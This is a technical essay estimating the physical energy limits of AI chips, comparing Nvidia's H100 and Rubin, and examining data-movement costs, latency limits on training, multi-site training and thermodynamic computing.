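The number of switches is based on a compact multiplier for 4-bit integers, which needs about 300 transistors. If a tenth of them switch in each operation, that makes 30 switches. The high end is based on ten times as many transistors, to cover control and other overhead, with all of them switching. The shortest wire length is based on transistors 2.5 nanometers wide, about five repeats of silicon's crystal pattern.

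With every quantity at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the transistors use 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation and the wires use 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Together, these figures allow 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead ran a simulation that drew values at random from the ranges, sometimes with correlations between them. Their central estimate was lower, at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, partly because whichever term is large dominates the total energy. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

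Even at this ceiling, an operation would take 74,000 times the Landauer bound. (The text gives 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules for kT ln 2 at 300 kelvin, but that is the value of kT. *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021) has 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 293 kelvin, which is correct. The slip doesn't affect the ceiling, because Ho and colleagues took the range for the energy per switch from earlier studies of transistors.)

The low end of that range is too optimistic for a large chip. 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules is only 7 kT, and thermal motion overcomes a barrier that low about once in a thousand attempts. In a chip with 336 billion transistors and a 2.38-gigahertz clock, thermal noise has about 8 × 10²⁰ chances per second to cause an error. Limiting errors to one a day requires a barrier of about 60 kT, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Using that as the low end would roughly halve the number of operations per joule at the middle of the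 ranges. Neural networks can tolerate some arithmetic errors, but a chip's control circuits can't.

The voltage range has a similar problem. Ho and colleagues assume the voltage stays high enough to ignore leakage, but at 0.1 volts leakage could easily exceed the switching energy.

The ceiling applies only to digital chips that represent bits by electric charge and discard that charge. Ho and colleagues exclude adiabatic circuits, analog computing, optical links, carbon nanotubes and memories that do arithmetic. They also leave out wires outside the arithmetic circuits, so fetching data from external memory would take additional energy.

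### From the H100 to Rubin

Nvidia describes Rubin in terms of a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 chips. The site's headline speed is 2 × 10²¹ FP4 operations per second, or 50 femtojoules per operation. But Nvidia marks that speed as "sparse" in its footnotes, meaning that it depends on skipping some of the arithmetic. For dense arithmetic, in which the chips perform every operation, the speed is 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second. Each operation then takes 71 femtojoules, which is 25 million times the Landauer bound.

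The sparse mode skips values close to zero, and Nvidia says most models need no changes to use it (ServeTheHome, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026*, 2026). Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin* that many engineers doubt the mode will work well. Either way, the 50 femtojoules are an average that includes operations the chip skips.

The site figure may be optimistic for dense arithmetic too. It allows 2,500 watts per chip for everything, including processors, networking and cooling. Chu and colleagues give two standard power settings for Rubin, 1,800 and 2,300 watts. In systems built on Blackwell, Nvidia's previous generation of chips, servers and networking raise the total to 1.74 times the power of the AI chips, according to the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* gives a further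 factor of 1.1 for cooling Rubin. If both factors apply to Rubin, a site that runs every chip at 1,800 watts needs about 3,450 watts per chip, and a dense FP4 operation takes 99 femtojoules.

Comparing single chips avoids these uncertainties. The figures below use dense arithmetic, with the H100 at 700 watts and Rubin at 1,800:

| Precision | H100, operations per joule | Rubin, operations per joule | Gain |
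|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.2 × 10¹² | 1.6 times |
| FP8 | 2.8 × 10¹² | 9.7 × 10¹² | 3.4 times |
| FP4 | not available | 1.9 × 10¹³ | – |

At 2,300 watts, Rubin's figures would be 22% lower. Efficiency rises about 14-fold from FP16 on the H100 to FP4 on Rubin. Lower precision accounts for a factor of nearly nine, and the remaining factor of 1.6 is the gain when both chips use FP16. The FP16 comparison somewhat understates hardware progress, because Nvidia chose to widen only the FP8 and FP4 circuits. The 3.4-fold gain at FP8 is a fairer measure.

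Lower precision saves energy because a simple multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so its size grows with the square of the number of digits. Wee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference*, used design software to count the gates. An 8-bit integer multiplier needed 391 gates and a 4-bit one needed 75. The circuit that adds each product to a running total shrank less, from 96 gates to 44, so the whole 4-bit unit needed about a quarter as many gates as the 8-bit one.

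Using fewer bits per number can't keep reducing energy use for much longer, because a number needs at least one bit. The width can be halved only twice more from FP4, and the adder will account for a growing share of the remaining energy. Loss of accuracy is likely to stop these reductions sooner. Wee and colleagues call 4 bits the practical operating point for language models because accuracy collapses with fewer bits.

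Better number formats can still reduce the circuitry needed for arithmetic at 4 bits. Wee and colleagues restricted a model's weights to zero and values spaced a factor of about √2 apart. The chip can then replace each multiplication with a shift of binary digits and, for half of the weight values, one addition. This reduced the multiply-and-add unit from 119 gates to 91. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, the format lowered average test accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points compared with ordinary 4-bit integers.

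Gate counts also show how much of Rubin's energy goes to something other than arithmetic. Chipmakers count a multiplication and the addition that follows as two operations, so 119 gates come to about 60 per operation. Ho and colleagues put the energy of switching a present-day gate at 10⁻¹⁶ joules or more. At that minimum, the arithmetic would take 6 femtojoules per operation even if every gate switched every time. Rubin takes 51 femtojoules at 1,800 watts, over eight times as much. Much of the difference comes from longer wires, the clock, on-chip memory, control circuits, leakage and the greater complexity of floating-point arithmetic.

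### From erasures to operations

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a rough research note by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) from the research organization Forethought, estimates how far chips could improve before reaching the Landauer bound. They reason that an 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it erases 8 bits, which they round up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. That gives a limit of about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. They put present chips at 10¹³ operations per joule, which leaves 6.5 orders of magnitude for improvement. Rubin's FP8 efficiency is very close to their figure for present chips.

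Ten erasures is far too few for an ordinary multiplier. Each gate can erase up to one bit when it overwrites its previous output without keeping a record of it. The supplement to *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) therefore sets the Landauer limit of a multiplier at kT ln 2 times its number of gates. It lists 8-bit designs with 33 to 384 gates. The 33-gate figure is hard to believe because that design is listed with only 168 transistors, fewer than the 300 that Ho and colleagues allow for a 4-bit multiplier. The 384-gate figure is close to the 391 gates that Wee and colleagues found.

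Floating-point arithmetic needs more gates than integer arithmetic because the circuit has to line up two numbers of different sizes before it can add them. In *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference*, van Baalen, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023) estimated that an FP8 multiply-and-add unit needs 53% more gates than an 8-bit integer one, or 183% more with a 32-bit running total. Wee and colleagues' integer unit has 487 gates, so adding 183% gives about 1,380 gates, or 690 for each of its two operations. *Addition is All You Need for Energy-efficient Language Models* (2024) estimates that the multiplication alone needs around 300 gates.

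The answer therefore depends heavily on what the chip erases:

| What the chip erases | Bits per 8-bit operation | Operations per joule at kT ln 2 per bit | Orders of magnitude above 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every gate's output, floating point | 690 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 4.7 |
| Every gate's output, integers | 240 | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 5.2 |
| Davidson and colleagues' assumption | 10 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 |
| Only final sums and activations | 0.002 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 10.2 |

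The last row is the reversible chip described earlier, which erases 40 bits for every 10,000 multiplications and additions. Davidson and colleagues present their limit, which assumes ten erased bits per operation, as one for non-reversible computing. But to erase so few bits, a multiplier would have to clear hundreds of intermediate results without erasing them, which is reversible computing. A chip that could do that could also erase far fewer than ten bits per operation. Their estimate of 6.5 orders of magnitude therefore overstates the possible improvement for ordinary logic and understates it for reversible logic.

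For ordinary logic, a better estimate of the distance to the Landauer bound is about five orders of magnitude, but the need for reliability reduces the possible improvement. If each erased bit releases 60 kT instead of 0.69 kT, about three orders of magnitude remain. The energy used by the wires reduces this to roughly two, which is the room left below the ceiling given by Ho and colleagues. Davidson and colleagues use the same ceiling for current types of chips.

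### When chips would reach the ceiling

In 2023, Ho and colleagues put the ceiling at 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The H100 has no FP4 mode, so they converted their FP4 ceiling to FP16 by dividing it by 16, assuming that energy grows with the square of the number of bits. Rubin has an FP4 mode, so its efficiency can be compared with the ceiling directly. The ceiling is about 240 times Rubin's efficiency at FP4 and, by the same conversion, about 130 times at FP16.

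Rubin, a newer chip with far higher FP4 performance, appears no closer to the ceiling at FP4 than the H100 did. The conversion was based on a 16-fold saving from FP16 to FP4, but Rubin achieves less than ninefold because the adders and other overhead do not shrink as fast as the multipliers.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that efficiency doubles every two years, and its *AI energy use* still put the improvement at roughly 40% a year in late 2026. At that rate, a 130-fold improvement on Rubin would take 14 years and a 240-fold improvement 16, so chips would reach the ceiling in 2041 or 2042. The factor-of-five uncertainty in the ceiling moves the date by about five years either way.

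The trend may not last that long. Over the four years from the H100 to Rubin, FP8 efficiency grew about 36% a year, close to the trend, but FP16 efficiency grew only 12% a year. In 2024, Epoch AI already listed a chip from Meta at 2.1 × 10¹² FP16 operations per joule, almost the same as Rubin.

Ho and colleagues cite the 2022 edition of an IEEE industry roadmap, which projects a supply voltage of 0.6 volts and a spacing between transistor gates that shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037. If wires shorten in proportion and the voltage falls from 0.7 volts, the energy needed to charge them drops by a factor of 1.7. Growth of 40% a year from 2026 to 2037 would require a factor of 40. Eliminating all of Rubin's energy use except the switching of its arithmetic gates would supply another factor of about eight, for a total of 14. The remaining factor of three would have to come from lower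 precision or from better transistors than the roadmap projects.

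## Moving data between memory, chips and sites

An AI chip's arithmetic circuits need a constant supply of numbers from memory and other chips. Moving a number usually takes far more energy than computing with it. It also takes time, which limits how fast a model can generate text and how large a training run can be.

### The energy to move a bit

In a 2023 table, Ho and colleagues put the energy of sending a bit across a chip at 0.6 picojoules (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules), reading a bit from external memory at about 5, and sending a bit off the chip at 1 to 10. A 16-bit operation took about 0.15 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number from external memory therefore took about 80 picojoules, over 500 times the energy of one operation on it.

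Landauer used a chain of memory cells to show that moving a bit has no thermodynamic minimum energy. Five picojoules is 1.7 billion times the Landauer bound, the minimum energy for erasing a bit.

Reading memory takes no less energy today. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips mounted beside the processor. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Galanopoulos et al., 2026) reports a read-heavy test on three of Nvidia's H200 chips. The memory drew 248 watts per chip, about 35% of the chip's power budget, while delivering 4.52 terabytes per second, or 6.9 picojoules per bit. The paper's model of HBM4, the next generation, gives 6.2 to 6.7 picojoules per bit, because faster operation offsets most of the savings from lower voltages. At 6.7 picojoules per bit, reading the memory of Nvidia's Rubin chip at its full 22 terabytes per second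 would take about 1,200 watts, more than half of the chip's power.

*RPU* (2026), which proposes a chip designed for AI reasoning, cites a reported figure of only 3.44 picojoules for the H200's type of memory. The H200 measurement includes standby power and the power needed to constantly refresh DRAM, which may explain part of the difference.

### Why wires use so much energy

A DRAM cell stores about 0.01 picojoules. Most of the energy used to read it goes into the wires between the cell and the processor. *RPU* gives a figure of 0.2 picojoules for each millimeter a bit travels within a memory chip, which is CV² for an ordinary wire at 1 volt. Each layer of the stack that the bit passes through adds 0.15 picojoules, and the interface to the processor adds 0.25. Power use also depends on the data being read. Olgun and colleagues found that an older type of HBM used 29% more power when the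 data made every wire in one internal connection change value than when those wires stayed constant.

Making wires thinner barely reduces the energy needed to charge them, because their capacitance per unit length hardly changes with size. Miller (2016), in *Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications*, cites an estimate that charging a wire only three transistor widths long takes as much energy as switching the transistor.

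Resistance causes a further problem. A wire's resistance and capacitance both grow with its length, so its charging time grows with the square of the length. Chip designers break long wires into short pieces joined by amplifiers, which can account for 50% to 80% of the gates on a chip. For simple on-off signals, Miller gives the maximum data rate of electrical wiring as roughly

rate ≈ (10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ bits per second) × area/length²

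where the area is the wiring's cross-section. A one-meter cable with a cross-section of 1.5 square millimeters could therefore carry 1.5 to 15 gigabits per second. The copper cables in Nvidia's Blackwell racks have this cross-section, according to Kohli and Teissier (2026), in *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter*, and such cables carry 200 gigabits per second over about a meter. Circuits at the two ends make up the difference by using several voltage levels and correcting the distortion. These circuits are also why the link uses 5 picojoules per bit, of which signal processing takes about 4.

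### What optical links change

An electrical link has to charge the wire, or at least the stretch that one bit occupies, to the signal voltage, while an optical link has to charge only the detector and the transistor connected to it. A photodiode releases about one electron for each photon it absorbs and can produce up to about a volt, however weak the beam's electric field is. Miller estimates that a detector one micrometer across, together with its transistor and a short wire, would need only 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules of light to switch a logic gate, which is 25,000 times less than the copper link uses per bit. Fiber loses so little light over ten meters that the distance hardly matters.

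Present optical links use far more energy than this because of the electronics around them. In most data centers, a module that plugs into the edge of the circuit board converts between electricity and light. Kohli and Teissier put its energy use at 10 picojoules per bit, plus 3.5 to get the signal from the processor to the module. Co-packaged optics moves the converter next to the chip, and they put the total for Nvidia's and Broadcom's versions at about 8 picojoules per bit. Copper therefore still uses less energy than optics at distances up to a meter, but more on longer links.

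Nvidia advertises a larger saving from co-packaging, with power use falling from 25 watts per port to 5, mainly because the link no longer needs a separate signal-processing chip. The electrical path is also much shorter, so about 40% of the signal's power reaches the converter instead of less than 1%. Kohli and Teissier's figures imply that the whole link's power use falls only by a factor of 1.7. Neither source is neutral, since Nvidia sells the product and Kohli and Teissier favor a rival type of laser. The cloud company Lambda put Nvidia's first co-packaged switch into production in June 2026, according to *Spectrum-X Photonics*.

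Miller's goal was 0.01 picojoules per bit for all links between a centimeter and ten meters long. Replacing each fast channel with many slow ones that share a clock would remove the circuits that combine channels and recover their timing. Kohli and Teissier estimate that the best laboratory devices of this kind would give a complete link of about 0.5 picojoules per bit, which is 50 times Miller's goal.

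| Operation | Picojoules | Multiples of the Landauer bound |
|---|---|---|
| One dense FP4 operation on Rubin | 0.05 | 18 million |
| One bit across a chip | 0.6 | 210 million |
| One bit through a copper cable, up to 1 meter | 5 | 1.7 billion |
| One bit from an H200's memory | 6.9 | 2.4 billion |
| One bit through co-packaged optics | 8 | 2.8 billion |
| One bit through plug-in optics | 13.5 | 4.7 billion |

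Another approach is to keep data on a single piece of silicon. Cerebras makes processors that fill an entire wafer, and *The xPU-athalon* (2026) reports that one moved data 161 millimeters with 34,454 times less energy per byte than an H100 system. The test probably measured mostly overhead on the H100 side, because the links themselves can't account for that ratio. Charging 161 millimeters of wire at 0.7 volts takes about 4 picojoules per bit on average for random data, so the H100 system would have to use over 100,000 picojoules per bit. Keeping data on the wafer avoids the energy used by link circuits, but it still takes energy to charge the wires.

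### Arithmetic intensity

A program can save energy and time by using each number it fetches from memory many times. Its arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs per byte fetched. If the intensity is lower than the ratio of a chip's arithmetic speed to its memory bandwidth, the arithmetic circuits wait for data. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts this ratio at around 300 for typical AI chips at 16-bit precision.

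Rubin's ratio at FP4 is much higher:

(50 × 10¹⁵ operations per second)/(22 × 10¹² bytes per second) ≈ 2,270 operations per byte

With dense arithmetic, which is slower, the ratio is about 1,590. An FP4 number occupies half a byte, so each number fetched must be used in over 1,100 operations to sustain Rubin's top speed.

Large matrix multiplications can keep a chip's arithmetic units from waiting for data. Multiplying two N × N matrices takes 2N³ operations, but the chip reads and writes only 3N² numbers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, calculate that an H100 working with 8-bit numbers needs matrices about 900 numbers wide to avoid this wait. The same calculation for Rubin with 4-bit numbers gives about 1,700.

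A language model normally generates text one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before. For every token, the chip has to read each weight the model uses from memory, and it performs only one multiplication and one addition with each. At FP4 that is 4 operations per byte, less than 0.2% of what Rubin needs to keep its arithmetic units busy. If a model uses 400 billion weights for each token, they occupy 200 gigabytes. Rubin takes 9 milliseconds to read them and 16 microseconds to do the arithmetic, so one chip can't give a single user more than about 110 tokens per second.

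When a chip serves many users together, it can fetch each weight once and apply it to everyone's next token. With about 570 users, Rubin would spend as long on arithmetic as on reading weights. Sharing reads also saves energy. Reading a 4-bit weight takes about 27 picojoules, while the two operations that use it take about 0.1 picojoules per token, so reading uses more energy than arithmetic until roughly 270 tokens share each read. But the chip also keeps a record of each conversation's earlier tokens and has to read it separately for each user, so long conversations still depend heavily on memory bandwidth.

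Memory with less capacity could deliver data more efficiently. *RPU* models a 768-megabyte version of HBM that would use 1.45 picojoules per bit, and puts current HBM at 2.4 times that. The smaller version would cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte but provide five times the bandwidth per dollar. A large model would need hundreds of these modules.

Data from other chips arrive more slowly still. Nvidia gives the rates for Rubin, and the table shows how many FP4 operations it would have to perform per byte received to stay busy:

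| Where the data come from | Terabytes per second | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's own memory | 22 | 2,300 |
| Other chips in the same rack | 1.8 | 28,000 |
| Other racks | 0.2 | 250,000 |

### The latency limit on training

Adding chips and cables increases bandwidth but doesn't make a signal arrive sooner. At the H100's clock speed of 1.83 gigahertz, light travels 16 centimeters per cycle in a vacuum and 11 centimeters in fiber. According to Miller, a signal in a long chip wire may travel at a fifth of the speed of light or less, so it covers at most about 3 centimeters per cycle.

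Within a data center, the electronics cause most of the delay. A hundred meters of fiber adds half a microsecond. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that even a tiny matrix multiplication on Nvidia's A100 takes 4.5 microseconds, and combining results from multiple chips takes several more. They assume 9 microseconds for each multiplication and its associated communication, in which time light could travel 2.7 kilometers.

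These delays add up because much of training has to happen in sequence. Each layer needs the previous layer's output. Developers also divide the training text into batches and adjust the model's weights after each one, so the next batch can't start until the last one finishes. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, a network has L layers with two matrix multiplications each, and training runs through them forwards and then backwards. A batch therefore takes at least 4Lt, where t is the delay per multiplication. A model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens, a common rule of thumb, in batches of b tokens, so

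training time ≥ 4Lt × 20N/b

The paper assumes that L is 100, b is 4 million and t is 9 microseconds. Each batch then takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so three months allow 2.2 billion batches. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with N = 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so the largest possible run is 120N², or about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Adding chips cannot raise this limit. It is proportional to the square of b/(Lt), so doubling the batch size or halving the delay quadruples it.

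Training becomes inefficient long before that. To use more chips, developers have to split the batch and the weight matrices into smaller blocks, which need more communication per operation. Eventually the chips spend much of their time waiting. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated H100s in servers of eight, joined by a standard network. The efficiency of a three-month run fell below 80% of a single chip's at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 7 × 10²⁸ for sparse models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The simulation assumes that chips never fail, which is optimistic.

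Better hardware moves the efficiency limit for models that use all their weights:

| Hardware | Largest efficient run, FLOP |
|---|---|
| H100 servers on a standard network | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| The same, with a tenth of the delay | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| The same, with the fast links inside servers extended to all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenfold cut in delay may be the most that anything like present technology can achieve.

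Rubin's racks already provide much of the improvement in bandwidth, because each joins 72 chips with fast links, rather than eight chips. For these racks at FP16, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula puts the bandwidth limit on efficient training at about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Delay then becomes the tighter limit, at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A run of that size would need about 95 million Rubin chips for three months, so cost and power would almost certainly limit training before delay did.

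The largest training run known in 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. If runs have kept growing 4.2-fold a year, the rate Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite, the largest now use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At that rate, they would pass the H100 efficiency limit in early 2028, but by then developers will be using newer hardware.

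The limit depends more on the assumed batch size than on the hardware. Beyond some size, larger batches barely improve each adjustment of the weights, and nobody knows exactly how this critical size grows with the model. The assumed batch of four million tokens is already out of date. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of up to 63 million, which would raise the absolute limit to about 6 × 10³³ FLOP. But developers now also train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which means more batches for the same computation. At 500 tokens per parameter, the limit falls 25-fold, to about 2 × 10³² FLOP. If batches can keep growing quickly, latency may never matter in practice. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's most optimistic case, the limit is 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and a run that large would use more energy than the world uses in a year.

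### Training across distant sites

Large batches also make it possible to train one model in several places. In 2025, Epoch AI studied a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber would connect the sites. Together they would hold about 3.7 million Blackwell chips and perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, a hundred times as much as Grok 4's training used.

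Every site would keep a full copy of the model and process its own share of each batch. The sites would then combine their proposed weight changes and start the next batch from the same updated model, so they would need to communicate only once per batch instead of once per layer. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel around the ring. If a 100-layer model had to wait that long for each of its 400 multiplications, every batch would take at least 9.6 seconds.

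Epoch AI assumed a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, and 2,000 trillion tokens of training data. Extrapolating from published experiments, it estimated a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. Training would then take 1.8 million batches of 4.8 seconds each. At 16 bits per parameter, each update to the weights is 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits. A link carrying 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable, would send it in 190 milliseconds. Including travel time, each exchange would take about 220 milliseconds and add less than 5% to the training time, even if computation stopped during the exchange.

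The network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the computers.

The result depends heavily on the batch size. With batches of 63 million tokens, each batch would take only 0.27 seconds, and the same exchange would add about 80% to the training time. Faster links could reduce that to about 9%, but no lower, because the 24-millisecond delay would remain. Epoch AI also assumes that engineers have solved the problem of coordinating the chips within each site, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph analyze.

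Companies have already trained models across shorter distances or on a smaller scale. Google DeepMind has trained one model across several data center campuses, according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites 1,000 kilometers apart. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that Microsoft, Google and others are building linked sites of about a gigawatt each. These projects all rely on dedicated fiber. An ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second would take about a second to send one training update for a model with only 560 million parameters.

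Spreading a training run over many sites adds points of failure, complicates the software and requires permits in many places. A single site can also run training methods that need more communication. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest single sites they can, and to spread training out mainly when they can't get enough power in one place.

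## Machines that compute with noise and analog signals

Analog machines represent numbers by continuous quantities such as voltages. The connections between their parts often serve as a model's weights, so the processor doesn't have to fetch the weights from memory. Thermodynamic computers also use thermal noise, which ordinary chips suppress with high voltages, as part of the calculation.

### Letting a circuit settle on an answer

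A thermodynamic computer is a set of coupled elements that thermal noise constantly disturbs. The user chooses the couplings so that the elements' combined energy V encodes a problem, lets them relax, and reads the answer from their states. The Langevin equation describes the motion of each element:

dxᵢ/dt = −μ ∂V/∂xᵢ + √(2μkT) ηᵢ(t)

xᵢ is the state of element i, such as a voltage. In the first term, −∂V/∂xᵢ is the force that pushes the element toward lower energy, and the mobility μ sets how fast it responds. The second term is thermal noise, where ηᵢ(t) is a random signal that averages to zero and whose values at different times are independent, and √(2μkT) sets the noise strength. If the couplings stay fixed for long enough, the elements visit each state with a probability proportional to e^(−V/kT).

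Two elements can solve the equations 2x + y = 4 and x + 2y = 5. The user gives them the energy

V/kT = x² + xy + y² − 4x − 5y

The force on the first element is then proportional to 4 − 2x − y, and the force on the second to 5 − x − 2y. Both forces are zero at x = 1 and y = 2, which is the solution. Noise keeps moving the elements around this point, so a single reading of x is typically off by 0.8, but the average of many readings approaches 1.

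The fluctuations in x and y also give the inverse of the equations' matrix, without the device doing any arithmetic. In this example, x and y each have a variance of 2/3, and their covariance, which measures how they vary together, is −1/3. These are the entries of the inverse. The method works if the matrix is symmetric and the energy has a single lowest point.

Normal Computing, a New York company, has built such a device. *Thermodynamic Computing System for AI Applications* (Melanson, Abu Khater and colleagues, 2023) describes a circuit board with eight coupled electrical oscillators, which was used to draw samples from bell-curve distributions and invert matrices. This shows that the principle works in hardware, but not that it is faster or more efficient. Measuring a variance to within 1% takes about 20,000 independent readings, or 20 milliseconds if the circuit needs a microsecond to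 produce each one. An ordinary processor can invert an eight-by-eight matrix in under a microsecond, since this takes only about 500 multiplications.

*Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026) describes Normal Computing's later chip, CN101, as "a digital thermodynamic computer for generative AI". If CN101 uses ordinary digital logic, its wires still lose their charge each time they switch, as in any CMOS chip.

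### Recognizing digits in simulation

In *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025), Stephen Whitelam, a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, simulated a thermodynamic computer that does the work of a small neural network. It has 64 hidden elements and 10 output elements, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Adjustable couplings connect the elements to one another and to the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit's image. An extra x⁴ term in each element's energy makes its response to a force nonlinear, which a neural network needs.

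He first trained an ordinary neural network, then adjusted the couplings until the simulated elements tended to move toward that network's internal values. The device reads its answer at a fixed time, long before it reaches equilibrium. It recognized 92% of digits, compared with 97.3% for the network it copied.

Whitelam estimates that a physical version would use about 10⁵ kT per digit. Supplying the pixels takes about 10³ kT, or up to 10⁵ kT if the hardware has to copy each pixel to every element that pixel acts on. Fixed couplings take no energy, but resetting them for every image would take about 10⁵ kT. The elements release about 10⁴ kT of heat. The ordinary network performs 26,432 multiply-and-add steps. At a picojoule each, they use about 5 × 10¹² kT, over ten million times the estimate for the physical version.

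The digital figure of one picojoule per multiply-and-add step comes from a 2014 source. Nvidia's Rubin uses about 0.1 picojoules for the two FP4 operations in that step, a tenth as much. A much larger correction would come from including the energy needed to turn stored pixels into analog forces, program the couplings, time the readout, and amplify and digitize the outputs, which the estimate leaves out.

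Extropic, a San Francisco company developing thermodynamic chips, estimates in *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (Amico, Jelinčič and colleagues, 2026) that reading nodes of its planned Z1 chip takes about 30 to 300 nanojoules. Even if one readout covered all 250,000 nodes, that would be at least 3 × 10⁷ kT per node. At that rate, reading Whitelam's ten outputs would take 3,000 times his entire energy budget. If loading a pixel took as much energy as reading a node, loads and reads together would take 2.3 × 10¹⁰ kT, and the saving over Rubin's arithmetic would fall from a factor of millions to a factor of about 28.

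This comparison is rough because Z1's nodes hold single bits and Rubin also uses energy to move data. But it shows that the circuits around the noisy elements can easily determine the result.

### Loading the problem slowly

*The thermodynamic freedom of a thermodynamic computer* (Whitelam, August 2026) describes a simulated device with the same number of elements that reached 97.25% accuracy from a single noisy run per image. Without thermal noise it would have reached 97.70%, so training had made the device tolerate noise well. A version without the x⁴ term reached only 90.5%.

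The new study also examined how to load an image while wasting less energy. In the two-element example, suddenly switching on the numbers 4 and 5 makes the elements slide down to the solution, which releases 7 kT of heat on average. Suddenly switching them off takes 14 kT of work, and the elements release another 7 kT as they return, so the whole cycle turns 14 kT of work into heat. Changing the forces gradually avoids most of this loss, as a slow voltage ramp does in an adiabatic chip.

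In Whitelam's simulation, the best result came from switching on the couplings over about half of the device's natural time unit, 1/μ. That run took more than twice as long as one with sudden loading. Its entropy production was at most 1.6 times the minimum set by the Wasserstein speed limit, which Whitelam describes as operating "within 40%" of the limit.

That minimum applies to moving these elements between the same starting and final distributions in the same time. Another device might recognize a digit with less movement, and so use less energy than this minimum. The minimum also excludes losses in the equipment that supplies the gradual forces and recovers the work, the same problem that has held back adiabatic chips.

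*Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) makes the same distinction between recoverable and dissipated energy for thermodynamic algorithms in general. A slow reset can recover the change in free energy from loading a problem, so the basic energy use is the work dissipated along the way. If loading and resetting are mirror images, each dissipates the same amount.

A thermodynamic computer can also run faster without retraining. If all its energies are multiplied by eight and external noise is added in proportion, it follows the same statistical paths eight times as fast. Whitelam finds that entropy production stays the same while heat rises eightfold and power 64-fold. That entropy calculation treats the added noise as if it came from surroundings eight times as hot. A chip in an ordinary room would release the extra heat at room temperature, so its total entropy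 production would rise.

### Why precision takes energy

Noise limits how many distinguishable values an analog signal can have. Consider an element held in place by a spring-like force of stiffness κ. Thermal motion gives its position a variance of kT/κ, so a stiffer spring makes it more precise but takes more energy to stretch. By Shannon's formula, a value carries at most ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits. Here the signal-to-noise ratio S/N is 2E/kT, where E is the average energy stored in the signal, so carrying n bits requires

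E ≥ ½ kT (4ⁿ − 1)

Each extra bit takes about four times as much energy. A digital memory needs only one more binary digit, each with a barrier of about 60 kT to make errors rare in a large chip:

| Bits of precision | Analog signal, least energy | Binary digits at 60 kT each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 kT | 120 kT |
| 4 | 130 kT | 240 kT |
| 8 | 33,000 kT | 480 kT |
| 12 | 8.4 million kT | 720 kT |
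| 16 | 2.1 billion kT | 960 kT |

By this measure, analog signals have the advantage only up to about 4 bits of precision. Today's wires use far more than 60 kT per digit, so analog circuits can compete at somewhat higher precision. One micrometer of chip wiring has thermal noise of about 4.5 millivolts. With a range of 0.7 volts, the wire could carry up to about 5.5 bits at once instead of one.

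Averaging repeated readings doesn't avoid the problem, because each extra bit of precision takes four times as many readings. Slow loading can recover the stored energy, but most analog circuits discard it as heat.

Some errors don't average out. In an analog compute-in-memory chip, the memory cells that store the weights also multiply signals by them, and a slightly inaccurate cell produces the same error every time. *ASSERT* (2026) studies these errors in diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The errors build up because the chip reuses its weights at every step, and the paper proposes adjusting how much new noise the model adds over time. It also cites a compute-in-memory system that was more than 100 times as energy-efficient on diffusion models as Nvidia's RTX 3090, a graphics chip from 2020.

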